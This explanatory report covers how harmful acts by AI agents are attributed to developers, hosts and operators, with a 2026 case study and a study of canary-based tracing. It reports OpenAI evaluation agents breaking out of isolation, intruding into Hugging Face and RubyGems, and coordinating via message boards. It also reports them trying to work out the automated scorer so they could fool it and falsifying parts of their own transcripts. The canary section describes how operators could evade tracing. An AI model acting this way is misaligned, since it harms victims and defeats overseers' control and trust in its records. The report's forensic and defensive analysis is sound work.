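# Assigning responsibility for AI-enabled sabotage and misuse across distributed compute, third-party hosts and contractors

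## What does it mean to attribute a harmful act by an AI system?

In computer security, attributing a harmful act that involved an AI system means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, which machine, model, account, person, organisation or state was behind it. Attribution has become a pressing question because of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line to take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. An agent can break into a server, send thousands of fraudulent messages or delete a database, and the victims often don't know whose agent it was.

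Responsibility, by contrast, is the duty to answer for an act under law or contract. It can fall on someone who took no part in the act, as when an employer pays for damage an employee caused. A court could know every fact about an attack and still have to decide who pays for it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for "human and institutional accountability" and does not claim that an agent is a legal or moral person.

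### Levels of attribution

Clark and Landau (2011) argued in *Untangling Attribution* that "the attribution problem" was several problems. Depending on the purpose, one might need to identify a machine's owner, its physical location, or the person behind the act. To stop a flood of traffic from thousands of hijacked computers, a defender needs only the network addresses of enough of those computers, but needs them immediately. To prosecute the hijacker, the police need to identify a person, but they can take longer.

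Attributing an act can mean identifying the machines used, the person who acted or the party ultimately responsible, and a scenario in Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* shows how much these answers can differ. An intruder takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco through the home computer of Karen, who lives in Arkansas. The intruder is George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group and is using a computer in Greece. Two weeks earlier, the head of that group had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who mentioned that something at the San Francisco facility was giving him trouble. The machines are Karen's and the one in Greece, and the person is George. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case that the party ultimately responsible is the crime group, Russia, China or Greece. Choosing among them depends on law and policy,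 so forensic evidence alone cannot settle the question.

AI systems add two levels, the model and the account, between the machine and the person. The model is the trained system whose outputs steered the act. Identifying it points to a developer, but a popular model has many customers, and one attack may involve more than one model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a lone operator who combined Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. The account is the customer record under which someone used the model. The levels above the account are the person who gave the instruction, the organisation that person was working for, and possibly a state, which is responsible for private attackers only if separate legal tests are met.

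Tracing an act from a machine to an account holder, and then to the person who gave the order, requires separate proof at each step. A network address shows where a machine connects to the internet, but not who is using it. An FBI official told Clark and Landau that "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person". An account may have been stolen. AI agents make the last step harder, because even the legitimate account holder may not have given the order. When Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers probe a set of working agents for two weeks, some of the agents followed instructions from people who had no authority over them.

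### Misuse, sabotage and unintended acts

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Sabotage is deliberately damaging or corrupting a system, product or project, whoever orders it. The two overlap when, for example, someone sends an agent to wipe a competitor's database. But a romance scam conducted by an agent is misuse without sabotage, and a data labeller who secretly adds bad examples to a training set can commit sabotage without using an AI system. An unintended agent act is harm that an agent causes although no person ordered or wanted it.

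Extortion, sabotage and accident can leave the same traces. Suppose a company's booking database disappears. The server log shows a valid password, a source address at a firm that rents out machines, and a few commands that copied the tables and then deleted them. An extortionist could have ordered an AI agent to do this, and so could a rival who wanted the company offline. An agent assigned to back up and clear old test systems could also have found the password in a shared folder and mistaken the live database for a test system. The agent's instructions would distinguish these cases, but they are stored elsewhere, on the operator's machine and perhaps in the records of the company that served the model.

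Lin illustrates attribution with an office example that predates AI agents. A worker finds a spreadsheet gone, and network records show that his supervisor's computer deleted it. The supervisor may have forgotten, she may be lying, someone may have tricked her into it, or someone may have logged in under her name. Lin says attribution usually becomes a concern once investigators have decided that there was foul play. That order works poorly for AI agents, whose operators may need to be identified even when there was no foul play. Chocron and colleagues describe a price-monitoring agent whose faulty settings lead it to overwhelm another firm's service. Nobody meant any harm, but that firm still needs to find the operator, if only to have the agent switched off.

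Some cases are hard to classify as either unintentional harm or misuse. Suppose an agent reads a web page on which a stranger has hidden an instruction, and it starts sending data out. Chocron and colleagues class this as unintentional harm because the operator meant well. But the stranger intended it, so it is misuse if the classification depends on the intention of whoever set the harm in motion. The logs will show the operator's account, even though the operator never asked for the data to be sent.

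### The parties and their legal reach

The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The host serves the model to customers over a network, and may also be the developer. A compute provider rents out machines and may not know what runs on them. The operator deploys an agent and sets its task. A user is anyone who gives the agent instructions, including the operator, a customer of the operator or sometimes a member of the public. Contractors are outside parties who do part of a developer's work, such as testing, data labelling or support. The victim suffers the harm. One organisation can have several of these roles. For example, a developer that tests its own agents on its own service is also the host and the operator.

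More than one party shapes what an agent does. Shapira and colleagues point out that the company behind the model influences an agent's behaviour through training and built-in constraints, while the agent's owner (roughly, the operator) influences it through instruction files and tool permissions. So even with a complete record of an incident, people may disagree about whose choices mattered.

What these parties can find out about each other, or stop, depends on their legal reach, meaning the power to make someone hand over evidence or stop an activity. That power comes from contract, jurisdiction, or physical or technical control.

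A host can suspend a customer because the customer accepted its terms, and a developer can include a right of inspection in a testing contract. But a contract generally binds only the people who made it, and the victim of an attack usually has no contract with anyone in the chain.

Much of a state's jurisdiction, the authority of its courts and police, ends at its border. In Lin's scenario, American investigators can subpoena Karen's internet provider to learn her name, then go to her home with a search warrant. If her computer had been in Brazil, they might have needed Brazilian permission. Even within one country the trace can fail, because the provider may have deleted its logs or may share one address among many customers. When an attacker passes through several machines, one unresponsive country is enough to break the trace, since the evidence linking one machine to the next may not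 last. Clark and Landau report anecdotal evidence that attackers seek out such countries.

Control is the most direct of the three. Whoever runs a service can read its logs or cut a connection without asking a foreign court, though doing so is not always lawful. A host that can close a running agent's account within minutes may have more practical power over the agent than any prosecutor does.

### How investigators attribute an attack

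*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) remains a standard account of how investigators attribute cyber attacks. Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels, which can begin on any of them. They reject the idea that a case is simply solved or unsolved.

At the technical level, analysts try to establish how the intrusion happened. They collect network addresses, digital fingerprints of malicious files, and evidence of the intruders' habits. The 2014 US indictment of five Chinese army officers described intruders who turned off their control infrastructure at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, on a timetable that matched office hours in Shanghai. Such patterns are easy to fake, as Rid and Buchanan concede, and investigators use them mainly to support what they already suspect.

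At the operational level, analysts consider what the traces leave out, including the skill and inside knowledge the attack required, the political situation, and similar attacks. They use this information to compare rival hypotheses. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, must have needed testing on centrifuges of the same type, which ruled out nearly everyone. At the strategic level, senior analysts and officials ask who was responsible and why, and check the analysis from the lower levels for weak assumptions. Motive is the hardest thing to establish. In Rid and Buchanan's example, a cyberattack that causes a minor power cut could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident during reconnaissance.

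Uncertainty therefore tends to grow as attribution moves from technical details to purpose. Forensic traces can show how an intruder got in, but a conclusion about why rests on hypotheses and judgement. In one successful case, Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, used registration data to link an intruder's handle, "cpyy", to a man named Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album, in a folder called "office", then led Hartley to a building in Shanghai that housed a unit of the Chinese army. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several kinds of source agree. For the same reason, they think states with strong intelligence agencies will do better than even very capable companies, since those states can add intercepted calls or human informants to the forensic record.

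The last stage is a public judgement, which should come with a stated level of confidence. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which adapts a US intelligence community scale, reserves "high confidence" for judgements that rest on consistent reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps or assumptions and a low potential for deception. High confidence is still not certainty. When the security firm Mandiant tied a long espionage campaign to a Chinese army unit in 2013, Lin notes, it claimed high confidence but also described the alternative, that another secret, well-funded group of Chinese speakers had been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. Governments often disclose less; according to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, only some official statements mention evidence, and few give a level of confidence.

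It is uncertain how much of this method still works when an agent carries out the intrusion. Office hours and native slang are clues about human operators, whereas an agent can work at any hour and in any language. Skill was a clue too, but if one person with two commercial models can break into several government bodies, a difficult intrusion probably narrows the list of suspects less than it did at the time of Stuxnet. However, an agent that depends on a hosted model may leave a log of what the model received and returned at each step, which older intrusions did not produce.

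### An example across six countries

A hypothetical case shows where the relevant records are kept. A user in country A buys access to a model from a reseller in B. A developer in C trained the model, and a host in D serves it. The user, who is also the operator, sets up an agent on a rented server in E, and the agent breaks into a company in F. In this example, the reseller forwards all its customers' requests to the host under a single account, and each party keeps ordinary business records in its own country. Real firms often store data in other countries, so more than one state may claim authority over the same file.

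| Party | Records it holds | What it lacks | Whose law governs the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and operator (A) | The agent's task, code and settings; logins for the reseller and the server | Possibly a full picture of what the agent did | A |
| Reseller (B) | Customer's name or email address, payment details, access keys, times of use | The agent's actions; perhaps the text of the requests | B |
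| Developer (C) | Training and test records; its agreement with the host | The requests, the customers and the attack | C |
| Host (D) | Text going into and out of the model, times, session numbers, the reseller's account | The user's identity; what the agent did with the outputs | D |
| Compute provider (E) | Rental account, payment details, network addresses, connection times | The agent's purpose; the model account behind it | E |
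| Victim (F) | Server logs, the source address in E, damaged files | The host, the account and the user | F |

Investigators in F can trace the user in two ways. One is through the rented machine, whose source address leads to the compute provider in E. The provider's rental records lead to a name in A, which may be false. Rid and Buchanan regard rented infrastructure as useful to investigators because the provider may hold registration details and logs.

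The other way is to trace the model, which is harder to start because the attack traffic may not show which host served it. If the investigators do find the host in D, its log will show only the reseller's account. They must then ask the reseller in B which customer was active at that moment before they can turn to A. If the same payment card bought the model access and rented the server, the two trails support each other and the investigators can be more confident. The developer in C can contribute the least, although newspapers would probably name it.

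The rented server in E is the one place that holds evidence of both the model's outputs and the attack, because the agent's program received the outputs and carried out the attack there. But the operator controls that server and can wipe it, and the compute provider may never have looked inside.

### What the victim sees and what the host sees

Even when no reseller is involved and no borders are crossed, attribution is hard because of what Chocron and colleagues call the observability gap. In their model of a hosted service, the host logs each call with its input, output, time, session and account. It does not see what happens outside its own service, including the agent's tools, the operator's handling of text before it reaches the model, and anything the agent does in the outside world. The victim has a detailed record of the attack but nothing that links it to an account.

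In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected and contained an intrusion by an AI agent and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately discovered anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that OpenAI was the company to contact, and the attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected.

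Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can close the gap in a single case by working through platform records, payments and legal process. They worry about the volume of incidents, because each one needs its own inquiry across several organisations while agents act at machine speed. They propose a shortcut called a canary, a distinctive signal that an authorised body plants in material the agent will read, so that the host can search its logs for it. Without such a link, a victim's report that an agent entered its server at ten past two could match any of the many sessions open at that minute. Even if the host's staff looked at the right session, they might see only a customer asking for help with a database script.

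## How were the AI intrusions of 2026 traced to the developer whose agents caused them?

In 2026 investigators traced two intrusions by AI agents to OpenAI. They traced the attack on Hugging Face within nine days because the victim and the developer shared findings while both were still investigating. Tracing the attack on RubyGems, a public repository of Ruby software packages, took four months and was done by outside researchers using public material. As far as the published evidence shows, neither attack was intended. OpenAI had given its agents tests and research tasks, and no person had told them to attack either target.

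### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found they had the same case

In June and July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI agent can exploit flaws in software. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the limits of their abilities, and it intended to keep the agents off the open internet. The isolation failed, and monitoring did not prompt staff to stop the agents in time.

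The first alert came two weeks before the attack, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the company's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, a second alert led responders to evidence that agents had gained administrator-level control of that service. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents in separate runs had also been leaving each other messages, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what that meant.

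These alerts came before the Hugging Face attack, so nobody could have used them to attribute it at the time. But OpenAI had learned which evaluation was producing agents that went out of bounds, and that evaluation would have been a good place to start looking when another company reported an intrusion by unknown AI agents.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems, and the company's staff detected the intrusion and cut it off. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 16 July, described a swarm of agents that seemed to run on software built for security research. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from and had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model the agents used. Hugging Face suggested it was either a "jailbroken" hosted model, meaning one tricked into ignoring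 its rules, or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

OpenAI, whose agents had caused the breach, first reacted as a customer. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The programmer Willison (2026) lists this contact under 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

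Just after noon UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own network. Within six hours, responders had linked the activity to ExploitGym and begun stopping the runs, but they saw no connection to Hugging Face. The detection was partly luck, because the agents had triggered the alert by attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI says those attacks contributed nothing to the Hugging Face compromise. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that day, it is unclear when OpenAI would have started investigating.

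OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July. Responders were reviewing files from an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, where the agents had been storing material. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion, and that it had also found the hostname of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account in its investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably involved, and said so publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

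### What each company could see

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruding agents between 9 and 13 July, according to the summary of its technical timeline quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The company recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a relay, and matched them to its own platform's logs. In mid-July, however, it could not link those actions to an operator, which is the observability gap that Chocron and colleagues describe.

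Both of its guesses about the model were wrong, and either could have misled investigators. They would have looked for a customer's account if someone had jailbroken a hosted model, and they might have had no host to ask if the model had open weights. In fact, OpenAI was the developer, host and operator. The timeline is more accurate on this point, but Hugging Face published it a week after OpenAI had come forward, and OpenAI contributed to it, so it doesn't show how far the victim would have got alone.

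OpenAI had the opposite problem. It had the test instructions, the transcripts of the runs and the files the agents had stored, but these did not show what had happened inside Hugging Face. It had found Hugging Face credentials but did not know that Hugging Face had already caught an intruder taking two of them.

OpenAI wrote only that the shared credentials made it "possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident". This caution was justified, because some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the public internet, and two unrelated intruders could have found the same ones. The Organization 1 account has a similar weakness as evidence, since the agents had got into it with a leaked credential. The hostname is better evidence, because outsiders would have had little reason to know or use it. All three matches together were very unlikely to be a coincidence,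 and OpenAI's records of its agents' actions then removed most of the remaining doubt.

It isn't clear whether Hugging Face already had the hostname on 16 July, or whether anyone there had recognised it. If so, one email might have settled the matter four days sooner. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### What the agents' records added

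OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), relies mainly on a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

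They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face describes the intruder as a single agent in its timeline, and a victim may have no practical way to tell one agent from several hundred. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. Fully identifying the models took longer than identifying the developer. OpenAI's statement of 21 July mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", but the company didn't explain until a week later that the unnamed model was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

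The search found no person who had ordered the attack. The agents were instructed to solve each test using one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Once agents reached the message board, they took assignments from other agents. One coordinating agent sent an estimated 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The people most closely connected to the attack were the staff who launched the tests, and they had asked for something else. These findings are the best evidence that the agents carried out the attack without any person intending it, and Hugging Face could not have found this evidence in its own logs.

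The transcripts also changed the account of the motive. Hugging Face thought the intruder wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI said much the same in July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Rid and Buchanan warned that motive is the hardest part to establish, and this seems to hold even when the intruder writes down its reasoning.

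There are good reasons not to treat these findings as a full independent check. OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, supplied all the data, and could redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flagged. They could not query the main model, to which OpenAI had restricted access, or search the company's systems themselves. Their remit did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's own investigation, so they did not examine whether OpenAI should have found the attack sooner.

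They tested whether the data was complete by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript behind each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts also agreed with Hugging Face's statement that it had cut the intruders off on 13 July, which is a useful check because Hugging Face's records did not come from OpenAI.

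The investigation was also harder because agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer rather than human investigators. But Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsification. They also could not rule out changes to the message board, because agents had obtained high-level access to the systems around it before OpenAI made the copy.

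Most transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model made errors, including overlooking a large amount of data for one draft chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI and say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI help. OpenAI's own inquiry was much larger and used 3 million hours of processor time, according to a company figure reported by Fortune (2026).

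I think the details, such as who coordinated what, are more likely to be wrong than the basic attribution. OpenAI had already accepted responsibility against its own interest, and the victim's evidence supported the same conclusion. A developer in that position has more reason to understate the extent of an attack than to invent its part in it.

### The flood of packages at RubyGems

RubyGems had no such help from the developer. From 11 May, thousands of malicious packages flooded the repository. On 12 May, Maciej Mensfeld of its security team warned publicly of "a major malicious attack", and RubyGems suspended new sign-ups for several days. The packages' purpose baffled researchers. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the packages retrieved information from UK local government websites, which was already public and could be obtained without going through RubyGems.

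Progress in tracing the intrusions then stalled, though at least one clue was public. On 7 July OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, published an entry, *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), for a RubyGems package called "oaifetchgemugkejy". The name begins with "oai", a common abbreviation for OpenAI. The entry might have been reason to ask whether OpenAI was involved, though it would not have justified an accusation on its own.

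A different case led to the attribution of the RubyGems flood. In early September the Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit, reported that a swarm of agents had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. About a week later, on 11 September, three of the four people behind that report published another that attributed the RubyGems flood to OpenAI's agents as well. They had four main clues, some much stronger than others.

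Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field. This is a good lead, but it doesn't prove who made them, because whoever uploads a package can type anything in those fields. An agent could plausibly have used "oai" to label its own work. It is less likely that the label was meant to lure programmers into installing the packages, since few would trust one called "oaifetchgemugkejy". But someone who wanted to frame OpenAI could also have used those letters.

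The researchers also judged that a language model had written the code. This is even weaker evidence, because ordinary programmers and criminals both use models to write code. The code could equally have come from an agent acting alone or a person using a chatbot, and the finding does not identify the model or its developer.

The retrieval methods were more distinctive. The researchers counted 1,397 packages that mentioned a web-retrieval service the wiki agents had used heavily. Many packages also contained a placeholder web address that the wiki agents had used to test whether they could post. Anyone can use the service, and the placeholder is common in programming examples. The combination is less common, though another developer's agents might have arrived at it if they faced similar obstacles.

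The most specific clue was a set of 49 files that both groups of agents had accessed. Its weight depends on how obscure the files were and how many each group had sought in total. The overlap means little if thousands of automated programs fetch those files every week, but it is hard to explain without a common source if they are obscure documents that a particular set of training tasks required. The Nightingale Collective acknowledged that the May agents had mostly gone after different files, but considered those files very similar in character. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the similar files and retrieval tricks the most convincing part of the case, given that OpenAI had already confirmed the wiki agents.

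The files and methods linked the two incidents to each other, but only OpenAI's admission about the wiki identified who was behind them. Without it, the researchers could have argued that the same unknown party was responsible for both, with "oai" as a hint about who that was. Even with it, they were relying on public traces and had no logs from the developer. I think a careful analyst would have called the attribution likely, but not high confidence on Sophos' scale.

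### What OpenAI confirmed and what it could have known

OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own and that they had used RubyGems to reach the internet, in its words "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". According to the Nightingale Collective, the agents ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a documentation site, and tried on 12 May to steal users' access keys. Willison says it is unclear whether the attempts to steal keys succeeded. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can carry out a benign task by harmful means. One agent had left a comment in its code describing the code as a "malicious crawler" for documents from Southwark, a London borough.

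The other dispute is about disclosure. The Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison thought either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its logs after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or it knew and decided not to tell RubyGems. He considered both possibilities bad.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI could have known earlier. OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. By late July the company was reviewing its models' wider activity and notifying the owners of other services. RubyGems had publicly reported a major attack, so searching that activity for its name seems like an ordinary step.

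However, a detail in OpenAI's August report favours the explanation that OpenAI had not made the connection. In the report, the earliest confirmed file that agents wrote to an external platform is dated 26 May, 15 days after the RubyGems flood began. Unless OpenAI meant the entry to cover only activity related to the Hugging Face investigation, it seems not to have known about RubyGems when it wrote the report. A third possibility, which the published evidence does not rule out, is that staff had seen the activity but never classed it as an attack because the tasks were harmless.

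The table counts the days from the start of each attack.

| Step | Hugging Face | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begins | 11 July | 11 May |
| Victim warns the public | 16 July (day 5) | 12 May (day 1) |
| Investigators link it to OpenAI | 20 July (day 9) | Report published 11 September (day 123) |
| Who made the link | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Nightingale Collective |
| Main evidence | Shared credentials, hostname and storage account | Package names, files and methods shared with the wiki case |
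| OpenAI confirms publicly | 21 July (day 10) | After the September report |

RubyGems warned the public sooner than Hugging Face did, so slow detection by the victim does not explain the longer delay in the RubyGems case. In July, the developer noticed a problem on its own side and contacted Hugging Face, but by the Nightingale Collective's account it never contacted RubyGems.

### Forged clues and false accusations

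Names are the easiest clue to forge, and criminals already use OpenAI's name. OSV's *MAL-2026-6582* (2026) describes a malicious package called "openai-agents-helpers", which collected identity and cloud configuration files from the computers of people who installed it. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* covers a malicious repository that reached Hugging Face's trending list under OpenAI's name. The attackers probably chose these names to win victims' trust, but a name chosen to shift the blame would look the same in a log.

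A forger could also copy the retrieval service, the placeholder address and the list of files, now that they are public. This would have been much harder in May, because the Nightingale Collective did not publish its findings about the wiki until September. A forger would have needed to know the habits of OpenAI's agents months before most people had heard of them. That makes a frame-up in the RubyGems case very unlikely, even leaving aside OpenAI's confirmation. The same clues will be weaker evidence in the next case, since publishing the evidence for an attribution shows imitators what to copy.

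Framing OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack would have been much harder. An outsider could have used the leaked credential to write to the Organization 1 account, and could perhaps have planted stolen Hugging Face credentials there. But the outsider would also have had to insert hundreds of matching transcripts into OpenAI's records. The agents' own tampering shows that such records can be forged, but it was on a far smaller scale.

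False accusations can also come from honest mistakes. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have improvised message boards too, so that behaviour does not identify OpenAI. An intruder's interest in ExploitGym would not identify OpenAI either, since other developers could run the same benchmark. People whose exposed credentials the agents used could also be wrongly accused, because a victim's logs may show only their accounts. Hugging Face stated in its timeline that the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in operating the evaluation.

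Schneier predicts that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For several days in July, Hugging Face could not identify its intruder and thought an open-weight model might be responsible. If an analyst had matched the intruder's style to a Chinese open-weight model, officials might have blamed the model's developer or even the Chinese government, although anyone can download and run such a model.

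An innocent developer would find it hard to prove that none of its agents was responsible. It might have to search the records of tens of thousands of runs, and outsiders would have to trust the search. If OpenAI did miss the RubyGems attack in its own logs for four months, even a sincere denial from a developer is weak evidence.

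## Can a victim's evidence be matched to the account that ran the agent?

A host can often find the right account by searching for a recognisable signal that someone has planted in what the agent reads, provided the operator isn't trying to hide. If the operator is hiding, the search produces a list of candidate accounts, and on a busy service nearly all of them will be innocent. Chocron and colleagues designed a search of this kind using planted signals called canaries, and tested it on agents that browse the web, hold conversations and attack websites.

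### How a canary search works

Suppose a scam agent is messaging a bank's customers, and the bank wants to find the account running it. An authorised party acting for the victims, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or the bank's own fraud staff, first takes over a customer's side of the conversation and writes replies that contain chosen signals. This is easy with an agent that answers messages. If the agent picks its own targets, the investigators have to guess where it will go next and leave a canary there, with a trigger that records when something reads it. If they guess wrong, they miss the agent but don't incriminate anyone else.

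The investigators note when the agent read the canary, then send each participating host the list of signals and a short time window around that moment, with some allowance for delays and clock differences. Each host scores every session active in the window by the number of signals in the model's input text. It ranks the sessions that score high enough, and its staff can warn, slow down or suspend the accounts behind them. They can also pass the results to the investigators, who may need a court order to learn a customer's name. The search runs inside the host, so the bank never sees other customers' sessions.

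An exact-text canary, which Chocron and colleagues call lexical, is a distinctive string such as an invented reference number. The host searches its logs for that string. A semantic canary is a property of the content, such as a caller's mood, the subject of a conversation or the layout of a web page. It can survive a change of wording, but the host needs a trained classifier to detect it.

A single semantic property, such as a caller's anger, isn't enough to identify anyone, because many callers share it at any given moment. The investigators therefore draw up a long list of candidate properties, pick k of them at random as signals and keep the choice secret from the operator. A session counts as a match if it contains at least m of the k signals. The list in the conversation tests had 30 properties, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five, so an operator who has the whole list still doesn't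 know which five to look for. To keep the signals inconspicuous, Chocron and colleagues estimated how often each candidate occurs in ordinary content and dropped the rarest and the most common ones.

### Exact-text canaries

Searching for exact text worked almost perfectly when the operator didn't interfere, recovering every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a test website's responses. The main weakness is that a code may never reach the model, because agents often strip or summarise a page first. When a language model did the stripping, the most durable kinds of visible code still got through more than 60% of the time. In the website attacks, codes in filenames and visible text generally survived better than codes in hidden fields.

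A long random code is extremely unlikely to appear in an unrelated session by chance. When an agent causes harm unintentionally, as when the price-monitoring agent overwhelms another firm's service, a single log search for a code in the server's reply could identify the account. The main risk is that other agents read the same code. A code on a public page would be read by every visiting agent, including those of search engines and curious researchers, so it is better placed in a file that only an intruder would open.

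The host also has to search the right logs. In the Hugging Face intrusion, most of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model, so a search limited to customer accounts would have missed them.

Deliberate rewording destroys an exact match, so Chocron and colleagues don't rely on exact text against an operator who expects it. But filtering reduced their attack agent's success rate from 46% of challenges with no filter to 27% with a filter that removed anything resembling a tracking code, and to 9% with a filter built to find canaries.

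### Semantic canaries and evasive operators

For web agents, Chocron and colleagues had a language model work the signals into 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and measured false matches on about 200,000 unaltered pages. They had a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, write 200,000 twelve-message conversations on everyday topics, and left about 180,000 of them unmarked. The cyber agent, also built on a small model, attacked fifteen deliberately vulnerable practice websites, and they used 150 sessions without canaries for comparison.

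With five signals per session, the results were as follows.

| Agent | Signals needed for a match | Detection, no evasion | Detection after general rewording | Detection after rewriting of known signals | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

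The false-match column gives the share of unmarked sessions that the host would wrongly flag. Requiring more signals lowers this share, but the host then misses more real agents. For web pages, requiring all five signals instead of four cut false matches from 10.6% to 2.0% but also reduced detection from 96.9% to 86.3%.

Rewording alone did little to help the operator avoid detection, because a reworded message keeps properties such as an angry tone. Detection in conversations fell to 19% when the operator knew the full list of properties and rewrote each one it found. This worked less well on web pages because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and body text, whereas a short message may contain a signal only once.

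Evasion makes the agent less useful to the operator, because the signals are part of what the agent needs to understand. When Chocron and colleagues used nine signals per conversation, the same rewriting made messages about twice as long and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in them, yet the detection rate was still 84.7%. In the cyber tests with six or seven signals, rewriting cut the agent's success rate by more than half. An operator could instead abandon every session that might be marked, but to escape a search for nine signals it would have to give up 84% of its unmarked conversations.

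How much this would deter a criminal is uncertain. Chocron and colleagues measured the damage with six or more signals, not the five in the table, so the damage that came with the fall to 19% is unknown. A fraudster who runs thousands of cheap conversations may not mind spoiling some of them, but an intruder after one valuable target has more to lose from a confused agent.

Most of their other caveats suggest that the results in the table are optimistic. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text to find signals in, and they didn't compare sessions of equal length. With only 150 unmarked cyber sessions, one false match moves the false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The conversations were synthetic, and real customers may write in ways that trigger the detectors more or less often. The design also assumes that the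 host is honest, keeps its logs and doesn't warn the customer. It doesn't work for operators who run a model on their own machines.

### How many innocent accounts a search returns

The host tests everyone who was using the service at that moment, so a false-match rate of 1.5% produces 1,500 false matches among 100,000 innocent sessions. The strictest conversation setting that Chocron and colleagues highlight requires six of nine signals and has a false-match rate of 0.20%, which still produces 200. At that setting, detection of marked conversations falls to 79%.

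Suppose there is one guilty session among N innocent ones. If t is the detection rate and f the false-match rate, a randomly chosen match has roughly a t / (t + fN) chance of being the guilty session. With 100,000 innocent sessions, the 1.5% setting gives 0.964 / 1,500.964, or about one in 1,560. The stricter setting gives about one in 250. At the web and cyber rates in the table, about 10,600 and 3,600 innocent sessions would match.

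This result is easy to misreport. If only 0.2% of innocent sessions match, it doesn't follow that a matched customer is 99.8% likely to be guilty. All of the matches may even be wrong. If the agent used another host, or one that refused to take part, the search still returns the 200 innocent sessions but not the guilty one.

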